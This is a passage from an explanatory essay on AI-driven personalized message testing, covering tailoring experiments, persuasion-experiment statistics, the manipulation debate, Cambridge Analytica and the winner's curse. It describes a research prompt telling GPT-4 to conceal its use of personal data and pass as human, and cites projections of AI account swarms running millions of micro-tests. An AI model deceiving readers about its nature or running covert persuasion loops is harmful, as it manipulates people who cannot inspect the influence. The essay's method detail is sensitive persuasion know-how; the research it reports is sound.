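# Massively personalized message testing: how AI can generate, test and select messages for each person

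## What the technique is and what came before it

Massively personalized message testing means trying many versions of a message on many people, measuring who responds to what, and using the results to decide what each person sees next. Charities, shops, political campaigns and fraudsters can all use it. Most of its parts are old, but the writing changed in the 2020s. Generative AI models, which create text or images on request, can produce thousands of versions of an appeal for less than a copywriter would charge for one.

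The process is a loop of five steps:

1. The sender collects facts about people.
2. It writes variants, meaning versions of one message that share an aim.
3. It delivers them.
4. It measures the responses.
5. It selects what worked and starts again.

A hypothetical bird charity has 100,000 past supporters and records of each person's region, last gift and how they joined. A language model writes 20 variants of an email asking for money to repair a nesting site. Some open with a single bird, some with the cost of the work, and some with the volunteers. The charity randomly chooses 10,000 supporters who will get no email, then sends each variant to 1,000 other randomly chosen supporters. After a week, it counts the gifts. A typical variant has brought in 20, and the best one, which opens with the volunteers, has brought in 31. The charity drops the weak variants, asks the model for new ones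 similar to the strong ones, and emails the next 20,000 people. By the third round, it has enough results to see that supporters who once came to an open day respond to emails about the volunteers, while people who joined online respond to emails about the single bird, so it starts sending each group its own email. With a record of each supporter's past responses, known as a persuasion profile, it could also choose emails for each person.

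A member of the charity's staff would probably still approve each round. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, project a version with hardly any staff, in which groups of AI-run accounts "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning messages at machine speed. This depends on the accounts picking up enough signals from readers.

### Four practices that people often run together

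| Practice | Question | In the charity's case | What generative AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Who gets a message? | Writing only to people who gave in the last two years | Little: databases and advertising platforms already do this cheaply |
| Tailoring | What should it say to this recipient? | Naming the reserve nearest the supporter's home | A great deal: a separate email for each person costs almost nothing to write |
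| A/B testing | Which variant does better on average? | Sending two openings to two random groups and comparing gifts | The supply of variants, though each one needs as many readers as before |
| Adaptive selection | What should go out next, given the responses so far? | Dropping weak emails after a week, or sending open-day visitors the one about volunteers | Something: a model can read written replies and draft the next round, but the statistics are old |

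A sender can do any of these without the others. A shop that shows one advertisement only to new parents is just targeting. People use the word "microtargeting" for both targeting and tailoring based on detailed data about small groups or individuals, which is one reason they cite evidence about targeting as if it were evidence about tailoring.

AI makes messages much cheaper to write, but testing them still takes many readers, and reaching those readers costs money. If each variant needs 1,000 readers for a usable comparison, 100,000 supporters are enough to test only 100 variants in a round, however many the model can write. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign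 methods. That is a useful saving of between a quarter and about half, but it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Writers on the subject use "persuasion" and "manipulation" inconsistently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Simon treats them as separate, because a persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator deceives them instead.

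Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, also keep the two apart, and define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. A persuader appeals openly to the other person's judgment, with arguments or incentives. A coercer removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim knows it. A manipulator interferes with the decision without the person noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness such as guilt, fear or a common bias in reasoning, though only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Targeting makes manipulation worse, because a sender who knows someone's particular weakness can aim at it. In their account, influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions on which people can normally rely. People don't have to understand every psychological mechanism at work on them for influence to be open. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet isn't hidden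 influence, because smokers can guess roughly why it is there.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrows the case of a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. The guilt trip is open, but it still looks like manipulation. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a trick would stop being manipulation when the victim saw through it, whereas whether it is manipulation should depend on what the manipulator did. He instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone manipulates when he uses a certain method to try to make another person do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be to do so.

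Susser and his co-authors can answer cases like the father's by saying that he coerced the daughter if she could not resist, and persuaded her with bad reasons if she could. This answer is consistent but strains ordinary usage, since people commonly count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Klenk's account also has a drawback, because it counts a parent who steers a small child without explaining as manipulative. Klenk accepts this by using the word without moral blame, so a further argument is needed to show that something manipulative is wrong.

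The two accounts differ on a true message that a sender chooses only because it works on this person. Suppose the bird charity tells one supporter that last spring's flood destroyed 40 nests. This is true, but other supporters receive other true facts, and she receives this one because people with her record give more when they read about losses. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which friends who know that you worry about your weight post accurate articles on the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. They judge this to be manipulation because you did not know of the plan. The charity's supporter knows more, since she can see that the email is an appeal and knows that appeals use moving facts. But she does not know that the charity picked this fact for her. If that is the hidden part, telling her would largely fix the problem.

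On Klenk's account, telling her would not fix the problem, which is that the loop would have sent her the highest-scoring email regardless of whether it gave her a reason to donate. The charity could address this by first discarding every variant that offers no real reason to give, then testing only the rest.

Automation makes the difference matter more. Susser and his co-authors hold that manipulation requires intent, but the loop may learn to write to lonely people late at night without anyone at the charity knowing. Susser and his co-authors can still object, since they also condemn strategies that a reasonable person should expect to end in manipulation. Klenk's test applies more directly, because a sender who chooses messages by response rates alone has stopped asking about reasons.

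The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree on how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and statutes define the distinction in their own terms. A workable compromise is to call influence manipulation when it works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, and persuasion when it works by giving them reasons they can inspect. By this definition, the flood email is persuasion if the supporter is moved by the loss of the nests and manipulation if it works by exploiting her loneliness, but nobody can tell which from reading the email.

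### From direct mail to the 2016 election

Mail-order sellers and fundraisers were testing messages by mail long before the web. They split a mailing list, sent each part a different letter, and printed a code on each reply slip to track which letter drew the most replies. Each round took weeks, and every variant needed its own print run. Websites removed most of that delay and expense. In an A/B test, a site shows randomly chosen visitors different versions of a page or message and compares what they do. A busy site can get a result within hours.

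Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign did this on Facebook on a large scale. Brad Parscale, its digital director, put the total at "over 5.9 million ads" between the party convention and election day, in an interview for Frontline's *Brad Parscale, Trump's 2020 Campaign Manager, Calls Facebook Ad Policy "A Gift"* (2018). An internal Facebook white paper gave the same figure, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's campaign says it was better at Facebook, and Facebook agrees* (2018). Hillary Clinton's campaign ran 66,000, according to the Benton Institute's *Trump's Campaign Said It Was Better at Facebook. Facebook Agrees*. Parscale had earlier told CBS that the daily average was 50,000 to 60,000, with peaks of 100,000, as Axios' *How Facebook fueled Trump's campaign* (2017) reported. That average is consistent with the total, since 5.9 million ads over the roughly 110 days from convention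 to election comes to about 54,000 a day. The peak is less certain, because the Benton Institute's *What Facebook Isn't Saying About Trump's and Clinton's Campaign Ads* gives 175,000 variations in a single day.

Many of the 5.9 million ads were variations of one another rather than separately written messages. Parscale told Frontline that 50,000 ads might differ only in "very, very small nuances", and Axios lists differences in design, colors, backgrounds and words. Ten headlines, ten pictures, ten backgrounds and five buttons make 5,000 combinations. The campaign then spread the versions that drew the most engagement on Facebook. It put 84 percent of its Facebook budget into ads that asked people to do something, such as donate, compared with 56 percent for Clinton. This was A/B testing on a very large scale, much of it for fundraising, and we can't tell from the counts whether the winning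 ads changed anyone's vote.

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, a brand of the SCL group of companies, claimed to go further by fitting messages to voters' personalities. In a 2016 speech quoted by Susser and colleagues, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said that the firm had used a large survey to predict the personality of every adult in the United States, and that it could tell from its data "exactly which messages are going to appeal to which audiences". In its marketing material, SCL claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adult Americans.

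The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the company's computers and spent three years on a wider investigation into the political use of personal data. The ICO's final letter to Parliament (2020) describes how the company got the Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that it had collected data on up to 87 million people in total. Data on about 30 million US voters eventually went to SCL.

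The regulator concluded that the claim of 5,000 data points "may have been an exaggeration", and its incomplete list of the company's datasets supports this. The largest dataset held 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and the Facebook "likes" dataset held 570 on each of 30 million. A person who appeared in every listed dataset with a per-person count would have had about 4,100 data points, and at most 30 million people could have appeared in all of them.

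SCL's methods were also ordinary, relying mostly on free, well-known software libraries. The ICO judged that the models were probably much less accurate on new people than on those whose data had trained them. Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public. The regulator found no involvement in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party. Facebook still paid a £500,000 penalty, SCL Elections was fined £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Nix received a seven-year ban on serving as a company director.

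None of this shows whether the tailored ads worked. The regulator was investigating data handling, so it did not measure opinions. It also could not establish which campaigns, if any, had used particular parts of Kogan's data. Susser and his co-authors call it "incontrovertible" that the firm's efforts worked at some level, which is more than the evidence supports. Testing that would have required withholding the ads from randomly chosen voters and comparing those voters with the rest.

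### How to read a persuasion experiment

A persuasion experiment makes that comparison by having a computer randomly assign each person either to get the message or to join a control group, which gets nothing or something irrelevant. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If the bird charity had instead compared people who opened its email with people who ignored it, it would mainly have been comparing keen supporters with less keen ones.

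The persuasive effect is the difference in response between people who were sent the message and people who weren't. Say the charity sends its winning email to 10,000 randomly chosen supporters and 3.0 percent give, while 1.0 percent of the 10,000 people it set aside give without it. The effect is 2.0 percentage points. A consultant could describe the same result as a 200 percent increase in donors, so it's worth checking whether an effect is reported in percentage points or as a relative increase.

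Another draw of the lot would have produced a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses how different. Where p₁ and p₀ are the shares who gave in the two groups and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, the usual 95 percent interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

For the charity, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 2.4 points. With 500 people in each group, it would run from 0.3 to 3.7, and the charity could not tell whether the email had a small effect or a large one. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

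Many experiments measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of counting gifts or votes. Simon describes one in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with chatbots and moved about 10 points on average, relative to a control group. Everyone may have moved a little without changing sides, so the result does not mean that one person in ten switched.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, write short messages on four political issues. Participants read a message tailored to their own traits, such as age or party, one tailored to the wrong traits, or an untailored one. Compared with a control group, and averaged over the issues, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones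 by 6.20.

The untailored messages moved opinion more than the tailored ones, but the gap could be due to chance (P = 0.226). If the two kinds worked equally well, a gap at least this large would still appear about 23 times in 100. The experiment therefore found no advantage for tailoring, but it didn't show that none exists. The messages with the wrong traits tested whether the fit itself mattered, since addressing someone's supposed traits may change how a message reads even if the traits are wrong. These messages moved opinion by 3.12 points, and the difference from correct tailoring could also be due to chance (P = 0.152).

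## Writing a different version for each person, and what tailoring adds

Other experiments have found that tailoring helps, but they gave the model different facts about people and compared its tailored messages with different alternatives. Much of the disagreement seems to come from those choices, so it helps to see first how a model writes a tailored message.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

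A sender can learn about someone in three ways. The person may state facts in a form or survey. The sender may buy facts from a data broker, or take them from records such as voter files and past orders. Or the sender may use software to guess them from what the person has written, liked or seen.

Software could infer people's traits before chatbots existed. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite a 2015 finding that software with 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. Language models can infer traits from ordinary text. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed every explicit personal detail from people's chat histories and asked Llama 3.3, an open-weights model, to guess each writer's country, gender and age. They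 scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed ones. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always naming the most common group.

AI can infer something about a person even from the ads on their screen. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini used these ads to guess Australians' preferred party and was right 41.6 percent of the time, far better than guessing from population figures.

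High accuracy doesn't always show that a model can infer a trait. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) asked several models to guess writers' traits from the text of their posts. Claude got race right 79 percent of the time, but 79 percent of the writers were White, so a program that always answered "White" would have done as well. Llama may have had more success because it worked from chat histories, which usually hold far more text than a post.

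The facts then go into a prompt, the instructions that a model receives. Hackenburg and Margetts used a template with a fixed part, in which they told GPT-4 to act as an expert in microtargeting, to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the reader, never to mention the personal details, and to pass as human. The variable part contained one to nine facts about "Person X", such as age, religion and party, and a request for about 200 words in favor of a position. Participants filled in a form, the program inserted their answers, and GPT-4 immediately wrote each message.

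Giving a model more facts about a person doesn't always make its message fit them better. In a trial run for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, and it tacked the traits on one after another instead of blending them. They ended up giving it only the trait on which each person was furthest from average.

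Tailored messages may also differ from generic ones less than one would expect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 write hundreds of generic and tailored messages, then plotted them so that similar texts sat close together. The tailored messages formed their own cluster. But when the researchers reduced each message to a one-sentence summary of its argument, the clusters overlapped, so tailoring had mostly changed how GPT-4 expressed the same arguments.

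### What 100,000 versions cost

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A 200-word message is about 270 tokens, and a prompt like Hackenburg and Margetts's is about 300. The bill is

cost = number of messages × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Writing 100,000 messages takes 30 million input tokens ($240) and 27 million output tokens ($1,080), for a total of $1,320, or about 1.3 cents per message.

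Smaller models are cheaper. The same job costs about $250 with Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at the prices listed by the software developer Simon Willison. At the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, it costs $165 with Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, or about $83 if the sender can wait for batch processing. A model that reasons before it writes costs more, because companies bill the reasoning as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning per message would add $4,000 to the Fable bill.

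Even amateur human writers cost far more. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, paid 164 members of the public $1 each to write charity posts, plus $10 bonuses for the ten best. They got 327 posts of at most 280 characters, for about 81 cents each. At that rate, 100,000 posts would cost $81,000, and each would be perhaps a quarter as long as the messages in the calculation. A professional who charged $40 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each 200-word message would cost $1 million for 100,000 messages and need more than 12 years to write them.

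A charity without AI would write one message for everyone, or one for each of a few groups, rather than hire a copywriter to write a different one for each person. Caffier and colleagues sorted their readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and 24 messages at $10 each cost $240. Cheap individual messages are therefore valuable only if they persuade better than a good message written for the group or for everyone.

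### Tailored messages against mismatched ones

Suppose the bird charity writes one email for retired birdwatchers and another for students, then sends each email to half of each group. Each group gives more after the email written for it. The charity has only compared each email with one written for the other group, so it still doesn't know whether tailoring works better than sending everyone the same email, since a single email about the flooded nests might have raised more than either.

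Several of the early experiments made this kind of comparison. In their first studies, Matz and colleagues asked GPT-3 for iPhone ads aimed at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone reserved and quiet. Participants compared the two ads, then took a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts, and the same pattern appeared for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a second round with 471 people, telling some of them that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities did not measurably change their preferences. If that holds elsewhere, telling the charity's supporter why she got the flood email might not weaken its appeal much.

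The result was weaker when each person saw only one version. People still rated a matching ad as more effective, but they weren't willing to pay significantly more for the phone.

Simchon and colleagues tested political ads. They took ten real Facebook ads and had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite others for people high or low in openness. About 800 people judged each model's ads, rating how persuasive they seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the fit between a person and an ad as

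mismatch = | z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness) |

where z is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Ratings fell as the mismatch grew, but only slightly. The coefficient was −0.08 in the larger study of real ads, −0.03 for ChatGPT's versions, and −0.01 for GPT-3's, which could be due to chance (P = 0.057).

They estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the middle of the scale. Someone can find an ad fairly persuasive without changing their vote, so their comparison with close elections goes too far.

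Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 people one-line phone ads, written by GPT-3.5 or by humans for readers high in openness or neuroticism. After seeing GPT-3.5's openness ad, readers high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.71 for other readers. They also gave higher average scores than other readers after the human-written openness ad. People high in neuroticism gave lower scores than others after both neuroticism ads, although those differences could be due to chance. The researchers randomized which ad people saw but couldn't randomize personality, so the higher scores for the openness ads may not come from matching, as people high in openness may just like new phones more.

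Their second experiment dropped tailoring. They showed 800 people pairs of complete ads, one made by humans and one made with newer models such as GPT-5. The AI ads were built on general principles such as expert endorsement, and people preferred them 59.1 percent of the time. In the side-by-side part of the first experiment, people had preferred the AI's tailored ads 51.1 percent of the time, roughly a tie. The models, pictures and tasks changed between the two experiments, so this doesn't show that general appeals work better than tailored ones, but it does show that people can prefer AI ads made without any information about the reader.

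### Tailored messages against generic ones

The last study by Matz and colleagues did include a generic ad. They went back to 297 people whose personalities they had already measured and had ChatGPT write ads for each of them. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one. They were also willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant.

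The generic ad was a weak baseline, however. Its full prompt was "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", with no mention of persuading anyone, while the tailored prompt at least gave ChatGPT an angle.

Hackenburg and Margetts made the generic message harder to beat by telling GPT-4 to act as a persuasion expert and make the message as persuasive as possible, whether or not they gave it information about the reader. They called the generic version the "best message", though nobody picked it from a set of candidates. Tailoring showed no advantage on average, but results differed widely between the four issues. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points relative to the control group.

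| Position the message argued for | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| On sanctions against China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| On support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| On renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |

On NATO, tailored messages beat mismatched ones by 4.66 points. An experiment with only those two groups would have reported a large, statistically significant success for tailoring. Yet the generic message beat the tailored one by 2.75 points, and that difference was significant too. With T for the effect of the tailored message, M for the mismatched one and G for the generic one,

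T − M = (T − G) + (G − M)

4.66 = −2.75 + 7.41

The tailored message beat the mismatched one only because the bad fit did harm. Beating a mismatched message therefore can't prove that tailoring beats a good generic message. The mismatched message is still a useful control. On digital privacy, messages tailored to the wrong traits did just as well as those tailored to the right ones.

Messages based on nine facts about the reader also did no better than messages based on one. Each additional fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.20). If these results hold more widely, a sender loses little by writing for groups instead of individuals.

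Teeny and Matz, two members of the Matz team, objected in a letter that the study did not rule out personalized persuasion by AI. They argued that GPT-4 hadn't tailored the messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected when the messages were based on simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the result did not settle the question, and said they had predicted gains from better models and methods. But they rejected the complaint about demographics, because party, age and race shape political opinions and campaigns have that data, whereas few have a personality test for every voter. They also noted that they had measured changes in attitude, while several of the studies cited against them had not.

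I think each side is right about a different question. Hackenburg and Margetts ran the better test of what a campaign could do with a voter file in 2023, but they did not test what a sender could do with years of a person's messages.

Argyle and colleagues ran a similar comparison in May 2024, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on what teachers may say in class about politics and society. GPT-4 argued against each person's view, with either a generic message or one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Its messages and conversations moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring made no clear difference. The experiments were large enough to detect a gain of about 1.5 points but could have missed a smaller one. A later study of about 77,000 people found that personalization added an average of 0.43 points.

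The donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues are especially useful because they compared tailored, generic and mismatched messages using real money. Each participant read six posts for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and divided ten cents between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised more than mismatched ones but no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts raised 13.7 percent of the ten cents, generic posts 11.1 percent and mismatched posts 11.0 percent, so tailored posts beat generic ones by about a quarter of a cent.

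Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human posts, this time written by members of the public for people like themselves. That change may have produced some of the gain, although the donation data can't separate the two kinds of author. The persuasiveness ratings are clearer. In the second experiment, readers gave GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts 4.94 and its mismatched posts 4.55.

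The largest field test used video. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, worked with an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products and randomly sent its customers one of three WhatsApp ads: an AI-generated video tailored to the customer's past purchases, a tailored image, or a generic video. The experiment covered 21,328 customers, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). The tailored video's click rate was 9.4 points higher than the tailored image's and 6.5 points higher than the generic video's.

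The 6.5-point difference is the better estimate of what tailoring added, since both ads were videos. But the company's marketing team controlled the wording, and the AI only turned it into a video of the brand's ambassador greeting each customer by name. Customers may have clicked because a familiar face said their name, and the experiment sent each of them only one ad, so it didn't test whether they would keep clicking. The savings are more certain than the persuasion. Kapoor and Kumar's rough estimate is $220,000 for 100,000 AI-made videos, compared with $12 million for filming the same number individually.

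### Debates with and without the opponent's data

The best-known figure in favor of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated issues such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

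When GPT-4 had the facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when they debated a person without the facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 in 100 people reached a certain level of agreement after debating a person, about 44 in 100 would reach it after debating GPT-4.

That comparison changes both the debater and the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original paper reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in the calculation. In the corrected estimate, the facts raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (P = 0.07). Tailoring may have helped GPT-4 a great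 deal or not at all. Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same facts.

A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cited the 81.2 percent as the effect of personalization itself and described a "consensus" on its decisive role. The study gave everyone outside the control group a tailored text, so it can't measure what tailoring adds either.

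### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they measured as well as in the comparison message. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and Margetts and Argyle and colleagues measured opinions on the issue. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that ratings of a message may overstate its effect, partly because people give the answers they think they should. Simchon and colleagues defend the ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in those outcomes unexplained.

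Ratings can also fail to show an effect or suggest the wrong one. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments with charity chatbots in which emotional language changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

The kind of data probably matters too, but it doesn't explain the results as neatly as Teeny and Matz's letter implies. Personality matching worked for a trip to Rome but not clearly for sneakers, and demographic matching raised donations in one of two experiments. None of these experiments settles the argument, because none compared the two kinds of tailoring on the same message. Purchase history, which Kapoor and Kumar used, may be more useful than either, because it records what the individual customer wanted rather than what similar people tend to want.

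A language model given demographic facts about a reader may stereotype them. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what each group believes, or may have reduced a varied group to its most common opinion. For example, a model told that a reader is a 70-year-old religious Republican might write about faith and tradition when she mainly worries about her electricity bill. Hackenburg and Margetts did not test this explanation directly, but it fits one of their smaller findings, that readers of tailored messages were 3 points more likely to think an AI had written them. Newer models may stereotype less, and nearly all of the tailoring experiments used models that AI companies have since replaced.

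Errors in the profile make things worse. In most of these experiments, participants supplied the facts themselves, so the profiles were almost always right. A sender who relies on inference will sometimes send a mismatched message by accident. If the profile is right with probability q, the average effect of tailoring is qT + (1 − q)M, which beats the generic message only when

q > (G − M) / (T − M)

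provided that the tailored message beats the mismatched one. Suppose a tailored message moves opinion by 6 points, a generic one by 5 and a mismatched one by 3. The profile then has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for tailoring to be worthwhile. Gemini's guesses about party, right 41.6 percent of the time, would fall well short.

When the profiles are good, even a tiny gain can cover the cost of tailoring. If the bird charity's average gift is $30, 44 extra gifts would cover the $1,320 cost of tailoring 100,000 emails. That would raise the share of people who give by 0.044 percentage points. None of these experiments could have detected an effect that small, and neither could the charity. If about 3 percent of supporters give, it would need roughly 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

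## Testing many messages on a crowd and keeping the best

Being able to write many messages cheaply can help a sender even if none of them are tailored. The bird charity could test 100 general emails on part of its list and send the best one to the rest. The gain depends on how much the emails differ in effectiveness and how accurately the test measures those differences.

### What a sender gains from more variants

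Call the number of variants K. Each variant has a true effect, which nobody can see, and a measured effect, which is the true effect plus an error that depends on who happened to land in its test group. If the sender keeps the variant with the highest measured effect, its expected advantage over a variant picked at random is

expected gain = σ² / √(σ² + s²) × m(K)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, s is the standard error of each measurement, and m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A larger σ means the messages really differ more. m(K) is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in variants adds less than the one before.

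The formula for the expected gain multiplies the winner's average measured lead by the fraction of that lead that is real. The measured effects have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), so the winner's measured effect is on average √(σ² + s²) × m(K) above the mean. Only a fraction σ² / (σ² + s²) of that lead is real, because the rest of the variation is error.

The formula assumes that the true effects and the errors are normal and independent. It understates the value of testing many variants if a few messages are far better than a normal distribution would predict, and overstates it if the variants are near-copies of one another. When the variants' true effects have a correlation of r, σ² becomes (1 − r)σ², so 100 rewordings of one email give the sender much less variation to choose from than 100 different arguments.

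Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, individual responses vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the sender splits 100,000 respondents evenly among the variants. Then s² = 225K / 100,000, and the results are as follows.

| Variants | People per variant | Winner's average lead in the test (points) | Winner's average true lead (points) |
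|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.13 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 18.37 | 0.20 |

The true lead peaks at about 0.93 points, with 50 to 60 variants. Beyond that, each new variant makes the comparison less accurate, and this loss outweighs the benefit of having another option. A sender with 10,000 draft emails would do better to test 100 chosen at random than to test them all. More respondents help slowly, and even a million would raise the peak only to about 1.3 points.

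### Why the winner disappoints

With 1,000 variants, the winner appears to be 5.13 points better than average but is actually 0.51 points better. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. It occurs because a variant is more likely to have the highest score if its error happened to be positive. Even if a sender tests three equally good messages, the one with the highest score will on average seem 0.85 standard errors better than it is.

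In the bird charity's first round, the best of its 20 emails brought in 31 gifts per 1,000 people, and a typical one brought in 20. If all the emails had been equally good, the top one would still have brought in 28 or 29 on average, by chance. So the charity has little evidence that opening with the volunteers works, and it should expect fewer than 31 gifts per 1,000 when it sends that email to everyone else.

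*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that a sender might care about. Suppose a charity tests two emails. Email A truly raises giving by 2.0 points and email B by 1.8, but B scores 2.5 in the test and wins. The charity has overestimated B by 0.7 points, which matters for its budget. It has also overestimated the best available result by 0.5 points, and it has lost 0.2 points by sending B instead of A, which is called regret. The first quantity minus the second always equals the third.

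The right correction depends on whether the sender wants to choose a message or forecast how the chosen message will perform. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the raw results were best for choosing. For forecasting, the raw results were best when the differences between messages were large, and cross-fitting was best when the messages were similar. Cross-fitting means choosing the winner with one part of the data, estimating its effect with another part, and then swapping the parts. Messages that differ by 0.5 points when individual responses vary by 15 are very similar, so a sender comparing them should use cross-fitting or retest the winner on new people.

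Corrections make estimates noisier. If a charity is testing whether an alternative beats its already good standard email, a correction can widen the confidence interval so much that the charity can no longer tell. Skipping the correction is also risky, especially over a long program of tests. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments with many variants, cites work by Lee and Shen showing that a company that adds up the gains from only its statistically significant A/B tests will overstate their total effect.

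### Getting more from the same respondents

An even split shows most respondents messages that are already doing poorly. Suppose the sender with 1,000 variants instead shows each one to 50 people, keeps the best 50 variants, and tests those on the remaining 50,000 respondents, 1,000 people each. The first round gains about 0.24 points and the second about 0.79. The total of roughly 1.0 is twice what the even split achieves with the same 1,000 variants, and slightly more than any single round could achieve with 100,000 people. A bandit algorithm makes this kind of adjustment continuously.

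The sender can also learn from features that the messages share. If the 1,000 emails combine ten openings, ten stories and ten closing requests, only 100 people read each complete email, but 10,000 read each opening. The standard error is 0.15 points for an opening, compared with 1.5 for a complete email. The sender can pick the best opening, story and request separately and combine them. This works if the parts contribute independently, but fails if, say, a sad opening only works with a hopeful request.

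A language model can look for useful features without anyone naming them first. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 headline tests from Upworthy, a news site that showed readers several headlines for the same article and counted clicks. In one test, a headline that presented Yoko Ono as New York's last defense against fracking drew 34 clicks from 2,734 showings. A plainer headline about saving the state's water supply drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings.

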